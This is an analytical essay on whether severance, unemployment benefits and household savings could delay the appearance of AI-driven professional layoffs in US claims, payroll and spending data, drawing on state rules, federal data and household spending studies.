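Many states treat severance as income and reduce or withhold unemployment benefits while it lasts. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Nonmonetary Eligibility* describes two main types of state rule as of 2021. Some states, including Texas, Georgia and North Carolina, deny the whole benefit for any week in which the worker receives severance. Others, such as Ohio, Michigan and Maryland, subtract the severance from the benefit. The difference hardly matters for a professional, because a week of severance at full pay is several times the maximum weekly benefit and reduces it to zero under either rule.

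A lump sum doesn't necessarily avoid the delay. Colorado divides it by the worker's usual weekly wage and postpones benefits by that number of weeks. New York does something similar, according to the law firm Levine & Blit, but only if the employer pays within 30 days of the last day of work. If the product manager received fourteen weeks of severance on her last day, she couldn't collect benefits in New York until the fifteenth week. If her employer gave her the full 90 days' notice first, about six months would pass between the announcement and her first benefit payment.

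California and Washington State, both centers of the technology industry, don't count ordinary severance against unemployment benefits. A software engineer in Seattle could claim the week after a layoff, even with eight months of severance on the way. This weakens the suggestion, which Allwork.Space reported in the spring of 2026, that generous severance was keeping technology layoffs out of the claims figures. It could be true of engineers in Austin or New York. If laid-off engineers in San Francisco don't claim, state rules would not be the reason. Some may not think $450 a week is worth the paperwork, or may wrongly believe severance disqualifies them.

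The delay also depends on which claims figure is used. Initial claims count new applications, including those from people who don't yet qualify, while continuing claims count people who keep claiming week after week. New York's Labor Department advises people to apply as soon as they lose their jobs, even if severance will delay the payments, because waiting could cost them benefits, according to an advice column in Newsday. Workers who follow that advice appear in initial claims within days. The column was answering a reader who didn't know whether to apply at once or wait until the severance ended. Initial claims come months late only when people in that position wait, and nobody seems to have measured how many do.

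Severance can plausibly delay the rise in weekly unemployment claims that exposes the crisis in Citrini's scenario, but probably for less time than the severance lasts. A sudden jump in claims would also require many workers' severance to end at about the same time.

### The federal test case

Something very similar happened to federal employment in 2025, when pay ended in September for the employees who had accepted the Trump administration's offer to resign. Many of them had stopped working months before. The federal Office of Personnel Management later put the number who accepted at about 144,000, according to American Banker's *Economy adds 64,000 jobs after October drop; Unemployment up*. That is nearly double the early count.

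In the revised BLS series, federal employment fell by no more than 26,000 in any month while the pay lasted. It fell by 179,000 in October and barely changed in November and December.

The government shutdown that autumn delayed the count further. BLS canceled its October jobs report and published the October payroll figure with November's on December 16. PYMNTS's *Federal Government Employment Dropped in October as DOGE Cuts Took Effect* reported the first estimate, a fall of 162,000 in federal employment, which BLS later revised. A federal employee who stopped working in March and stayed on the payroll through September would therefore have appeared as a lost job in published data about nine months after stopping work. Continued pay accounts for six months of that delay, and the usual wait for data and the shutdown account for the rest. There is no October unemployment rate because BLS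 could not interview households after the fact.

Continued pay also delayed the losses in the employment figures, which showed federal employment falling in October, although in many cases the work had ended in the spring. In *Federal layoffs trigger a sharp slowdown in job growth*, Elise Gould (2025) cited the October losses as part of a significant slowdown, with job growth averaging only 17,000 a month over the six months to November.

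The program is good evidence that pay after the end of work can hide job losses from payroll data, and of how long it can do so, though it did not involve personal savings. It is much weaker evidence that a wave of private layoffs could go unnoticed, because everyone knew about the offer, newspapers reported how many people had taken it, and MNI had predicted the October drop eight months earlier. Private companies lay people off on different dates and pay severance for different lengths of time, so their losses would probably appear gradually.

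People on severance stay in the payroll count only while they receive ongoing payments, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary* (2025). Someone who gets the same money as a single check on the last day is no longer on the payroll the following month. Cloudflare's departing staff would have healthy-looking bank balances either way, but the payroll survey would count them until the end of 2026 if the company paid them every month, whereas they would have dropped out of the count by June if it paid them all at once.

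### Health insurance

Notice, severance and benefits replace some of the lost pay, but a layoff also creates a new expense for workers insured through their job, because the employer stops contributing to the premium. Most working-age Americans with health insurance get it through their own or a relative's employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 71% of private-sector workers can join a medical plan at work and 46% do.

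Workers who lose their jobs can usually keep their health plan for up to 18 months under a federal law known as COBRA. The employer has to offer the coverage but doesn't have to pay for it, according to the outplacement firm Right Management. Workers can also buy a plan on an Affordable Care Act marketplace or join a partner's plan, which is often the cheapest option for two-earner couples.

Suppose a family health plan costs $2,200 a month and the employer had been paying $1,650 of it. After the layoff, the household pays the full $2,200 to keep the same coverage, which is more than California's entire unemployment benefit of $1,950 a month. The product manager with $180,000 in savings and $15,000 a month in spending could have lasted twelve months with no other income. The extra premium cuts that to just under eleven. California's benefit adds back about three weeks, so her savings still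 run out before twelve months.

Employers often pay for insurance during the severance period, as Cloudflare did for its US staff. The household then loses its severance pay and its subsidized insurance at about the same time.

The new premium can also make the household's spending look healthier than it is. An employer deducts the worker's share from her pay before it reaches her bank account, while she pays a COBRA premium from the account itself. A family that has cut $1,000 a month from restaurants and travel but now pays $2,200 for insurance would show higher total spending in its bank records than before the layoff.

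## What savings professionals actually hold

Severance and unemployment benefits rarely last a well-paid worker through a long job search, so she eventually relies on her savings. But a professional can own a great deal and still have very little she can use to pay next month's mortgage.

Suppose a 50-year-old engineer lives alone, earns $150,000 a year and spends $9,000 a month. Her house is worth $700,000, and she owes $300,000 on it. She has $420,000 in a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, $30,000 in shares and $18,000 in the bank. Her net worth is $868,000. If she lost her job, the bank balance would cover two months of spending and the shares about three more. The other $820,000 is in the house and the 401(k), and would be slow or expensive to turn into cash.

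Her retirement savings are about average for her age. *Average Retirement Savings by Age, According to the Fed* (FitzGerald, 2026) gives an average of $415,800 for ages 45 to 54 in 2025, though a small number of very large accounts raise that figure. Her net worth is far above the median of $253,700 for the same age group in *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed* (Beren, 2026).

### Rich on paper

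*The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth* (2014), by the economists Greg Kaplan, Giovanni Violante and Justin Weidner, found that about a third of US households lived hand-to-mouth. These households had liquid assets, after subtracting card debt, of less than half of one paycheck. Roughly two thirds of them were what the economists called "wealthy hand-to-mouth" because they owned a home, retirement savings or other wealth that was costly to turn into cash.

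Keeping so little cash can make sense. Employers often add money to a 401(k), the government defers tax on it, and a larger down payment saves mortgage interest, while a checking account pays almost nothing. A couple who expect to keep their salaries would miss out on these gains by leaving $50,000 in the bank. But if one salary stops, they have to sell something, borrow or cut back almost at once.

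The engineer isn't hand-to-mouth by this definition, because she has $18,000 in the bank and half of her two-week pay is about $2,900. The definition covers households that would struggle to reach the next payday, but a job search can take six months or more. Many professionals who aren't hand-to-mouth would still run out of cash long before they found work.

### Savings by occupation

The most direct evidence on savings and AI comes from *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), which examines whether the workers whose jobs AI could change most are also best able to cope with losing them. Its measure of AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help with, not a prediction of layoffs.

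Manning and Aguirre covered 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of the US workforce. They took data on savings from a Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024 and calculated:

net liquid wealth = total wealth − equity in homes, businesses and vehicles − unsecured debt

They then compared the logarithm of each occupation's median with its AI exposure and found a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Workers in more exposed occupations tend to have more savings, although exposure accounts for only about a third of the variation between occupations.

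In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) include savings as one of four equally weighted parts of an index of adaptive capacity. The index estimates how well workers in an occupation could handle a job loss. The other parts are how easily their skills transfer to other occupations, how dense the job markets are where they live, and how many of them are 55 or older. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and about 86% are women.

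These figures support part of Citrini's claim, since professionals seem to have more to fall back on than other office workers. They also suggest that savings would hide less if AI reached clerical workers first, because a secretary with little in the bank has to cut her spending soon after a layoff. Administrative support has the highest AI exposure of any major occupational group, 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.400 for professionals and managers.

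But not all of the 26.5 million could live on their savings for long, because savings make up only a quarter of the index. Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers have high net liquid wealth but only middling scores, because their skills are specialized or many of them are older. An occupation whose workers had modest savings could still score well if they were young, lived in large cities and had skills that many employers wanted.

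A more serious problem is that the formula counts retirement accounts. The engineer's net liquid wealth would be $468,000, enough for 52 months of her usual spending. Without her 401(k), she has $48,000, enough for about five months. Professionals often hold much of their savings in such accounts, so the formula probably overstates how long their savings would last by more than it does for clerical workers. The correlation with AI exposure would still be informative, but part of it would reflect retirement savings.

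Manning and Aguirre warn that a figure for an occupation hides large differences among its workers, and they note in their Brookings summary that two software developers may have very different amounts of liquid savings. Some of the medians also rest on very few people, since an occupation needed only 15 survey respondents to be included. Even if the median software developer had enough savings to last six months, a quarter of developers could run out in the first month, and they would be the first to cut their spending.

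### How much cash families have

The best source on family savings is the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve has run every three years since 1989. The Fed published the 2025 results in October 2026. The median family had $8,200 in transaction accounts (checking, savings and money market accounts), while the average was $62,900, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Have $62,900 in Cash on Average* (2026). The average is nearly eight times the median because a minority of families hold very large balances.

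The median balance was $8,000 in 2022. Consumer prices rose by an average of 3.6% a year between the two surveys, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). That is about 11% in total, so the median balance in 2025 bought roughly 8% less than the median balance in 2022.

Cash balances rise steeply with income and education. Bankrate, a personal finance site, reports that the median balance in 2022 was $900 for families in the lowest income bracket, $23,370 for those with a bachelor's degree and $111,600 for those in the top income bracket, which started at $245,400 a year. Citrini's product manager would not have reached the top bracket on her $180,000 salary alone. The $180,000 in liquid assets she had in the earlier examples was also generous, since it exceeded even the top bracket's median cash balance. However, her total could include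 shares and other securities.

Cash savings vary much less with age than net worth does. By Beren's figures, median net worth in 2025 was $33,000 for families under 35 and $411,900 for those aged 55 to 64. But Experian's *Average Savings by Age in America* puts the typical cash balance in 2022 between $5,400 and $8,700 for every age group up to 64. Most of the wealth families gain as they age seems to go into homes and retirement accounts.

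How many months a cash balance lasts depends on what a family spends. The 2025 survey was the first to include a question about total spending apart from housing. The median was $33,700 a year and the average $48,700, while the top tenth of earners averaged $138,800 (FitzGerald 2026, *The Average American Family Spends $48,700 a Year (Not Counting Housing)*). The table divides typical cash balances by these amounts, first without housing and then with an assumed monthly housing cost of $1,500 for all families, $2,500 for graduates and $4,000 for the top tenth.

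| Families | Typical cash | Monthly spending without housing | Months of cover without housing | Months of cover with housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $8,200 | $2,810 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Bachelor's degree | $23,370 | $4,060 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Top tenth by income | $111,600 | $11,570 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

The results are rough. The balances for graduates and top earners are from 2022, but the national median rose so little that they are probably close to current levels. The spending figure for graduates is the average for all families, so it may be too low. The figure for top earners is an average raised by a few very big spenders, so a typical family in that group could last longer than the table suggests. All the figures assume the household has no income, but many families in the top tenth have two salaries and would lose only one.

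The table's figures for the top tenth fit Citrini's claim that high earners could keep up appearances for two or three quarters. Graduates in general would run out after about four months. Many professionals would fall between those two rows, since a good engineer or lawyer may earn well above the average graduate without reaching the top tenth.

The spread around these medians is wide. In a Bankrate poll, only 46% of US adults said they had enough emergency savings for three months of expenses. In the Federal Reserve's annual household survey, 55% said in 2024 that they had set aside enough for three months. Both figures cover all adults, and the share must be higher among professionals. Still, a sizable minority of well-paid workers probably have less than three months' spending in the bank.

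The credit bureau Equifax (2026) puts median household deposits at $26,438, more than three times the Federal Reserve's figure of $8,200. With the housing cost assumed in the table, that would cover the typical family's spending for about six months instead of two. Some of the gap may come from people forgetting accounts when interviewed for the Federal Reserve's survey. Equifax may also include certificates of deposit, which the Federal Reserve doesn't count as transaction accounts. Equifax sells its data to financial companies, and the Federal Reserve's method is far better documented, so $8,200 is the safer figure. Still, if the survey misses part of what families have, savings could hide job losses for longer than the table implies.

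### Turning wealth into cash

The top tenth of earners had a median net worth of $3,669,900 in 2025 (FitzGerald, 2026, *The Top 10% of Earners Have a Median Net Worth of $3,669,900*). Their typical cash balance is about 3% of that. How long such a family can hide a job loss therefore depends on how much of its other wealth it can access, and how much it loses by doing so. Even among families that can access this wealth, many may prefer to cut spending rather than pay a penalty.

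Shares outside a retirement account are the easiest to use. A sale puts money in the bank within days, and the federal tax on shares held for more than a year is usually 15% of the gain. If half the value of the engineer's $30,000 in shares were gain, she would owe at most $2,250. But only 19.0% of families owned individual stocks directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026). Some of the other families own investment funds.

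Shares are also least reliable in a crisis like the one Citrini describes. If the engineer's holding fell by 38%, as the S&P 500 does in the scenario, it would be worth $18,600 and cover two months instead of three. Technology workers often own shares in their employer, and those shares could fall just as they lose their jobs.

A 401(k) holds much more, but people who withdraw money before age 59½ generally owe a 10% federal penalty on top of ordinary income tax. If the engineer had no other income for a full year and lived entirely on her 401(k), income tax would take about 16% of her withdrawals and the penalty another 10%, so she would have to withdraw about $12,200 a month to spend $9,000. At that rate the account would last almost three years, not counting state tax or investment returns, and she would then be in her early fifties with no retirement savings.

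The cost depends on when she withdraws the money. If she lost her job in November, a withdrawal that month would come on top of most of a year's salary, and income tax would take 24% of it. With the penalty, she would keep 66 cents of each dollar. She would keep more if she waited until January, when her taxable income starts from zero. The plan normally withholds only 20%, so she would have to pay the rest of the tax the following spring.

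Workers who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can withdraw from that employer's plan without the penalty. Savers with a Roth individual retirement account, which is funded with after-tax pay, can also take out their own contributions at any time without further tax or penalty. But if a worker has borrowed from her 401(k) and can't repay the loan by the tax deadline for the year she left her job, the government usually treats the unpaid balance as a withdrawal and charges the tax and penalty on it.

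The engineer also has $400,000 of equity in her house. Lenders often let owners borrow until they owe about 80% of the home's value, which in her case would be another $260,000, or 29 months of spending. Owners usually do this with a home equity line of credit, which works like a credit card secured on the house. But lenders want proof of income, and someone who has just lost her job may have none. If she opened the line while she was still employed, she could draw on it after the layoff, though the lender may freeze it if her finances get much worse.

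She could also sell the house, but that might take months, cost tens of thousands of dollars in fees and leave her paying rent. Refinancing for a larger amount has the same income test as a credit line, and it could replace an old low-rate mortgage with one at a higher rate.

Credit cards are often the quickest way to borrow because they need no new application. Their interest rates commonly exceed 20%, and at 22% a $20,000 balance costs about $370 a month in interest. Most mortgage lenders don't accept cards, so a household can charge groceries and flights but still needs cash for its largest bill. Someone with a high credit limit could keep her card spending normal for several months while her debts grew.

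The share of families behind on loan payments rose from 12% in 2022 to nearly 20% in 2025, according to *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too* (Money Talks News, 2026). This is weak evidence about professionals, because *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026) linked the increase to inflation's toll on lower-income Americans. A household already behind on its loans before a layoff would have little chance of borrowing enough to get through it.

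## How spending changes after a job loss

After a layoff, a family with enough savings to cover six months of spending could keep spending as normal, or it could cut back in the first week to make the money last. Citrini assumes that well-paid families keep spending. Researchers have tested this with bank and shop records that show what people spent each month before and after losing a job.

### Three predictions

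Take a lawyer who lives alone, takes home $8,000 a month and spends all of it. She has $48,000 in liquid assets, enough to cover six months of spending. She loses her job without severance or benefits, and she has twenty years of work ahead of her. The calculations below ignore interest and raises.

Under the permanent income hypothesis, she spreads her spending evenly over those years, based on what she owns and expects to earn. If she expects an equally good job in six months, she can spend $7,800 a month from the first day and still rebuild her savings by the end. That is a cut of 2.5%, which few people would notice. If she expects the new job to pay 16% less, the average loss after five years in Washington State, she can afford only about $6,550 a month. She cuts her spending by 18% at once, while her savings are still intact.

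The buffer-stock model adds uncertainty about when the lawyer will find work, so she keeps some savings in case the search is long. Every month without an offer makes a long search more likely, so she trims her spending a little further. Her spending might fall gradually from $7,600 in the first month to $6,500 in the sixth, and she reaches the seventh month with some money left.

A present-biased person gives far more weight to this month than to any later one. She plans to cut back next month, but each month she puts it off again. She spends $8,000 a month until her account is empty and then has to cut almost everything. A hand-to-mouth household has no savings, so its spending falls at once.

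The lawyer's job loss stays hidden for the full six months only under present bias. But someone who always puts off saving rarely builds up $48,000. She would be more likely to have that much if it came as a lump sum, such as severance. The people most inclined to keep spending as before usually lack the savings to do so for long.

### American bank accounts

Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, used anonymized JPMorgan Chase records to follow 182,361 American households that received unemployment insurance between January 2014 and June 2016. Their main measure was spending on nondurables, such as groceries, restaurant meals, fuel, utilities and clothes, and it excluded mortgage payments and large purchases such as cars. To remove the effects of seasons and inflation, they compared these households with others in the sample that still had their jobs in the same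 month.

Spending fell by 6% at the start of unemployment, then by less than 1% a month while unemployment benefits lasted. When the benefits ran out, usually after six months, spending by people still without work fell by 12% in one month, more than in all the earlier months combined. It stayed low for at least five months after that.

Household income was about 17% below its old level while the benefits lasted and 46% below it once they ended. Spending also fell at both points, but by much less.

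The second fall in spending was predictable because the end date of the benefits was known from the start. By the fifth month, a recipient had about a 75% chance of still being out of work when the benefits ended, according to *Consumer spending during unemployment*, Ganong and Noel's summary for general readers on Microeconomic Insights. A careful planner would have started saving months before then.

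Ganong and Noel checked whether the end of benefits caused the drop in spending, since something else might happen to people after six months without work. In Florida, which paid benefits for only four months at the time, spending dropped after four months. New Jersey had no waiting period, so many workers received their first benefit check while their last paychecks were still arriving. Household income there rose by 10% for one month, and spending rose with it, although these workers knew their pay was about to stop.

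Unemployed households borrowed almost nothing on credit cards to replace lost income, though many had large unused credit limits. Balances on Chase cards rose by about $20 a month during unemployment, which paid for less than 0.5% of spending. Ganong and Noel could not see cards from other banks, but studies that covered all cards found similarly little borrowing.

The initial fall may be larger than 6% in a bad recession. *Consumption Smoothing During the Financial Crisis*, which used a monthly survey panel of American adults run by the research organization RAND, found that total household spending had fallen by about 17% by the second month of unemployment. That measure includes durable goods, which families can easily put off buying, and the respondents were looking for work in a much worse labor market.

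### Which model fits

Ganong and Noel tested the models by building a simulated household that chooses how much to spend and how hard to look for work each month. Leaving out the job search, the household tries to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c₀) + β · [δ · u(c₁) + δ² · u(c₂) + δ³ · u(c₃) + …]

Here c₀ is spending this month, c₁ is spending next month, and u is the satisfaction the household gets from spending. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, so people prefer steady spending to large swings. δ is slightly below 1 and makes each later month count slightly less than the last. β is an extra discount on everything after the current month. The household follows the buffer-stock model when β = 1, but when β = 0.5 it is present-biased and all future satisfaction counts half as much as it would with β = 1.

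With β = 1 (no present bias), simulated spending fell at the start of unemployment and then declined gradually, with no extra drop when benefits ended. Actual spending dropped sharply at that point. Limited access to credit couldn't explain the drop, because a household can prepare for a fall in income by saving in a bank account, without a loan. When every simulated household had β = 0.5, the drops at the start of unemployment and at the end of benefits were both much too large.

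The model worked best when about a quarter of households had a β of roughly 0.5 and the rest had one of about 0.9, close to the buffer-stock model. This mixture cut the model's error on Ganong and Noel's measure from 350 to 99. It also predicted spending in Florida much better than the buffer-stock model did, although they had not used Florida's data to build it. Present-biased people put off looking for work as well as saving, so they made up a third of those still unemployed by the fifth month.

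The data can't show whether a minority of households cut their spending sharply or most cut it a little. Ganong and Noel looked for two distinct groups in the size of individual spending cuts, but monthly bank balances vary too much to reveal them. Both patterns would look the same in the average, but how well savings and severance hide a job loss would differ much more between households in the first.

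The permanent income hypothesis fits the evidence worst. Ganong and Noel compared states with different benefit levels and found that each extra dollar of benefits raised nondurable spending by 27 cents. At that rate, the loss of cash alone explains $127 of the initial $158 drop in monthly spending, so little of the drop can be explained by households expecting to earn less for years. Some probably had no reason to expect that, since many benefit recipients find similar work quickly. Still, the result supports the suspicion that people treat a job loss as temporary until the money runs short.

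The drop in spending when unemployment benefits run out at six months matters less for professionals than for others, because benefits replace so little of their pay. For a well-paid worker, the equivalent is the end of severance, which is just as predictable and cuts income by much more. If a quarter of professionals are also present-biased, that group would cut spending sharply when severance ends, while the rest would already have been cutting back for months.

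### Where the money came from in Denmark

American bank records show how much spending fell, but not everything that kept it from falling further. *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) traces nearly all of these factors by linking accounts at Denmark's largest bank to government records on pay, benefits, mortgages and families. It studies 10,002 people who lost a job between July 2010 and December 2015 after at least 18 months of steady pay. It follows each household until two years after the job loss, whether or not the person had found new work.

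Because they could see the money going in and out, the two sides of this sum had to match:

lost pay − benefits = spending cuts + lower saving + partner's extra pay + money from family and other sources + new borrowing and smaller debt payments

The average household lost pay equal to 6.9 months of its usual disposable income. Government benefits replaced two thirds of that, leaving a net loss of 2.36 months. The items on the right add up to 100.7% of the net loss, so the researchers seem to have missed very little.

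| How households met the net loss | All | Liquid assets below two months' income | Liquid assets of two months' income or more | Single | Couples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss, in months of household income | 2.36 | 2.21 | 2.93 | 3.56 | 1.54 |
| Spending cuts | 30% | 41% | 11% | 36% | 22% |
| Lower saving in liquid assets | 49% | 31% | 65% | 53% | 44% |
| Partner's extra pay | 7% | 6% | 8% | 0% | 17% |
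| Money from family and other sources | 10% | 22% | −2% | 18% | −3% |
| Borrowing and smaller debt payments | 5% | 5% | 7% | 1% | 10% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate estimate. A negative figure means that households received slightly less from that source than before.

In Denmark, total spending fell by 6% in the month pay stopped and then stayed 4–5% below its old level for two years. The initial drop was the same in the United States, even though Danish benefits are much more generous.

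The split by liquid assets is the best evidence for Citrini's claim that savings can mask job losses. Households with at least two months' income in deposits and securities largely kept up their spending. They covered only 11% of their lost income by spending less, and that estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be zero. Households with fewer liquid assets covered 41% that way.

"Lower saving" can mean putting less into an account as well as drawing it down. The average household in the sample had been adding to its savings before the job loss. In the month pay stopped, most of the change came from people drawing down what they had, but in later months a growing share came from people saving less than before. This should matter a good deal to professionals, because a couple who used to save 15% of their pay can absorb a 15% fall in income without drawing on their savings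 or spending less.

A partner helps mainly by already having a salary. Couples lost 1.5 months of household income, while single people lost 3.6. Partners also earned somewhat more after the layoff, which covered another 17% of the couples' loss, but this came from partners who already had jobs, and the share of partners in work did not change significantly. In the appendix to *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel show the same thing for the United States. Households with a second earner on a shared account cut their spending by $94 a month at the start of unemployment, compared with $184 for accounts in one name. The second salary made the income loss smaller, but both groups cut about 40 cents of spending for every dollar of income they lost.

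Andersen and colleagues left out couples who worked for the same firm, because both might lose their pay at once. Two accountants married to each other would face a similar risk if AI led many employers to cut accountants, even if they worked for different companies. A partner would therefore probably protect a household less in an AI shock than in these figures.

Help from relatives and friends is less dependable. Money from family and other sources covered a tenth of the average loss, but that figure includes sales of cars and other belongings and has a large margin of error. Households with little cash received the most, while those with savings received nothing extra, probably because they didn't ask.

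Job loss did not lead homeowners, who made up 63% of the sample, to borrow more against their homes, though a small share switched to mortgages with lower monthly payments. The country studied has a well-developed mortgage market, so American professionals are unlikely to get much more cash from their homes after losing a job.

These results are hard to apply to the United States mainly because Danish benefits covered two thirds of the lost pay and could last up to two years. If benefits had replaced only 13% of the lost pay, the share that a Californian earning $180,000 gets for six months, the average household's net loss would have been about 6.0 months of income instead of 2.36. Covering 49% of that loss from savings would take about three months' income, which is most of the cash that a typical graduate family has. Spending cuts would have to be two and a half times as large even if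 they covered the same 30% share, and they would probably have to cover more.

### Cuts that start before the pay stops

Danish white-collar workers started spending less as early as five months before their pay ended. Blue-collar workers kept their spending roughly constant until the month their pay stopped. The difference is probably because white-collar contracts guarantee at least three months' notice, while some blue-collar workers can lose their jobs with a day's notice.

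This is close to the opposite of Citrini's account, in which factory workers cut back first. The Danish professionals and office staff began cutting their spending when they learned of a layoff, while they were still being paid and a payroll count would still have included them. Their spending would have been a leading indicator of the job losses, although a faint one, because the early cuts were small and gradual.

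American workers get much less notice, but they can often tell that their jobs are at risk. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the family survey that the Chicago Fed also used, food spending fell by 2.7% in the one to two years before people became unemployed, when they still had their jobs and their income had not started to fall. Spouses were also more likely to enter the labor market when their partner learned that a job was at risk.

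Professionals who watch their employer replace one team after another with software have more warning of a job loss than most people. Some will save more in advance, which lowers their spending before the job loss and makes their savings last longer after it. Their spending then falls less suddenly, which hides the job loss fairly well, though partly because they had already cut back.

### Spending a severance check

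Severance gives households the most room to keep up their spending, and the evidence suggests that they use it quickly. In the Brazilian study, workers received a lump sum averaging 4.7 months' wages when they were laid off, and they raised their spending by 35% at that point. Gerard and Naritomi found that having more free time to shop did not explain the increase, since workers who immediately found a new job raised their spending just as much. Workers fired for misconduct received no payment, and their spending dropped sharply and stayed down.

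Like the Americans, the workers then cut their spending abruptly when their unemployment benefits ended. Their spending on nondurables was flat in the months before and fell by 8–13% afterwards. They had nearly five months' wages in hand at the start, so most could have avoided this drop by spending the lump sum more slowly. A year after the layoff, those still without a registered job were spending 17% less than they would have otherwise.

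Gerard and Naritomi interviewed 136 people who were applying for unemployment benefits in São Paulo. Most said they would not have wanted all their benefits as a lump sum on the first day, because they needed to control their spending or avoid spending everything at once.

Danish workers with large severance payments were more cautious. Andersen and colleagues identified them by looking for people whose income rose by at least half just before their pay ended. These households also raised their spending before the job loss and then cut it, but they saved enough of the money to stay much closer to their old spending throughout the next two years than people without severance did.

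It is hard to judge from these studies how fast an American professional would spend severance. The Brazilian workers earned about $670 a month on average, so many may have been buying things they had long needed. The Brazilian data also cover only goods, and only purchases where shoppers gave the cashier their tax number. The Danish sample is closer in income to American professionals. If it is the better guide, a laid-off manager with fourteen weeks of severance would probably not cut card spending for the first month or two, and might even increase it slightly.

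How a company pays severance could also affect spending. If people spend money as they receive it, monthly payments keep their spending steady, while the same amount in one check raises it briefly and leads to an earlier decline.

### What households cut first

A family can quickly cut back on restaurant meals, but moving to a cheaper house takes months and costs a lot. The economists Raj Chetty and Adam Szeidl call expenses like housing "consumption commitments." Because households avoid changing them, even a modest cut in total spending falls heavily on everything else.

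Suppose $5,000 of the $8,000 the lawyer spends each month goes on her mortgage, insurance, utilities and car loan. If she expects a lasting loss and cuts her spending to $6,550, the whole cut comes out of the other $3,000. Her total spending falls by 18%, but her spending on things like restaurants and shopping falls by almost half. Even if she spent nothing beyond the $5,000, her $48,000 would run out in less than ten months unless she sold the house or the car.

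Andersen and colleagues found this pattern in Denmark, where households kept paying the same utility bills but cut back sharply on restaurants and bars. Grocery spending fell by about as much as total spending. In the American data, Ganong and Noel compared the month before benefits ended with the month after:

| Type of spending | Change when benefits ended |
|---|---|
| Home improvement | −20% |
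| Department stores | −18% |
| Restaurants and other food away from home | −16% |
| Groceries | −16% |
| Drugstores | −15% |
| Medical copayments | −14% |
| Hotels and rental cars | −10% |
| Utilities | −5% |
| Loan installments | −4% |
| Insurance | −3% |

Spending on loan payments and insurance fell least. The households cut spending on groceries as much as on restaurants, and they also spent less on medicine. By then they had been out of work for half a year, and most had started with little cash. A professional with savings would probably cut home improvements, travel and restaurants first, and groceries much later if at all.

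Late loan payments are a slow sign of job loss. In Denmark, the share of households behind on a debt had risen only half a percentage point above its usual level of about 5% by the end of the second calendar year after the job loss.

### What the samples say about high earners

None of these studies looks at well-paid professionals separately. The households in the Chase data had a median pre-tax income of about $62,000, and a typical one had about $4,100 in liquid assets. The Danish workers earned about $75,000 on average, and 28% had a higher education. Citrini's product manager earned $180,000. A reader has to extrapolate from the better-off part of each sample to learn anything about people like her.

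Savings make the cuts smaller but don't eliminate them. Ganong and Noel divided the households they studied into three groups by how many months of spending their liquid assets could cover. In the first months of unemployment, the top third cut spending by 24 cents for each dollar of lost income, and the bottom third by 46 cents. When benefits ended, the cuts were 14 cents and 27 cents.

Affluence can also make cuts larger, because well-off households have more to give up. Andersen and colleagues found that households that spent a small share of their budget on groceries, and so had more room for luxuries, met 39% of their loss by spending less, compared with 19% for households that spent a large share. Professional households usually have both a low grocery share and a lot of cash. In the Danish data, a low grocery share goes with larger cuts and a lot of cash with smaller ones, and the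 study had too few households of each kind to separate the two precisely.

Spending cuts also vary with age. Workers under 47 met 46% of their loss by cutting spending, compared with 21% for older workers, mainly because they had less saved. So a 30-year-old software developer on a high salary may behave more like the average worker than like a senior partner at a law firm.

American professionals would tend to cut their spending by more than any of these figures, because benefits replace much less of their pay, as the Danish comparison showed, and a graduate's loss of earnings may last for decades. Neither the Danish nor the American bank study follows people long enough to see how families adjust to a permanently lower salary. Dickens, Sederberg and Triest (2018), in *How Do Households Cope with the Loss of Earnings Following Job Loss?*, concluded from the 1996 to 2008 panels of a Census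 Bureau survey that most households probably couldn't avoid substantial cuts during very long spells of unemployment.

Average spending falls at once after a job loss, by about 6% in both the American and the Danish bank records, and some white-collar households start cutting before their pay stops, so the premise that displaced professionals keep their spending level is too strong. But spending falls by much less than income, and households with a few months of cash cut least. A reasonable guess is that a professional with six months of savings would cut spending by 5–10% in the first month or two, mostly on restaurants, travel and the house, then reduce it slowly while the money lasts. That would hide most, but not all, of the lost income. A present-biased minority would not cut spending until their severance ran out, which would hide the whole loss until then.

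## An estimate of how many months spending can hold

How long a household can keep spending after a layoff depends on its severance, savings, unemployment benefits and what anyone else in the home earns. No published study combines these for American professionals, so the estimates below are original calculations that use survey data for some inputs and assumptions for the rest.

### The formula

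months of cover = S + L ÷ (C − U − P)

S is the number of months of severance at full take-home pay. L is the household's liquid assets when the severance ends, C its monthly spending, U its monthly unemployment benefit and P any other household income, usually a partner's take-home pay. The part in brackets is the monthly shortfall. A household with $20,000 in liquid assets and a monthly shortfall of $5,000 can maintain its spending for four months after any severance ends.

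Benefits usually stop after six months. If a household still has money then, the amount left is L minus six months of the shortfall. Dividing that amount by C − P, the larger shortfall without benefits, gives the number of additional months the money will last. If the partner's pay alone covers the spending, the money never runs out.

JPMorgan Chase researchers use a simpler measure, the cash buffer, which is how long a person could keep spending with no money coming in and no new credit. Their *Household Cash Buffer Management from the Great Recession through COVID-19* found that the median buffer changed by only a few days of spending between 2008 and 2019, while unemployment ranged from 10% to below 4%. Current savings are therefore a usable starting point even if the labor market worsens, although professionals may not behave like the median adult.

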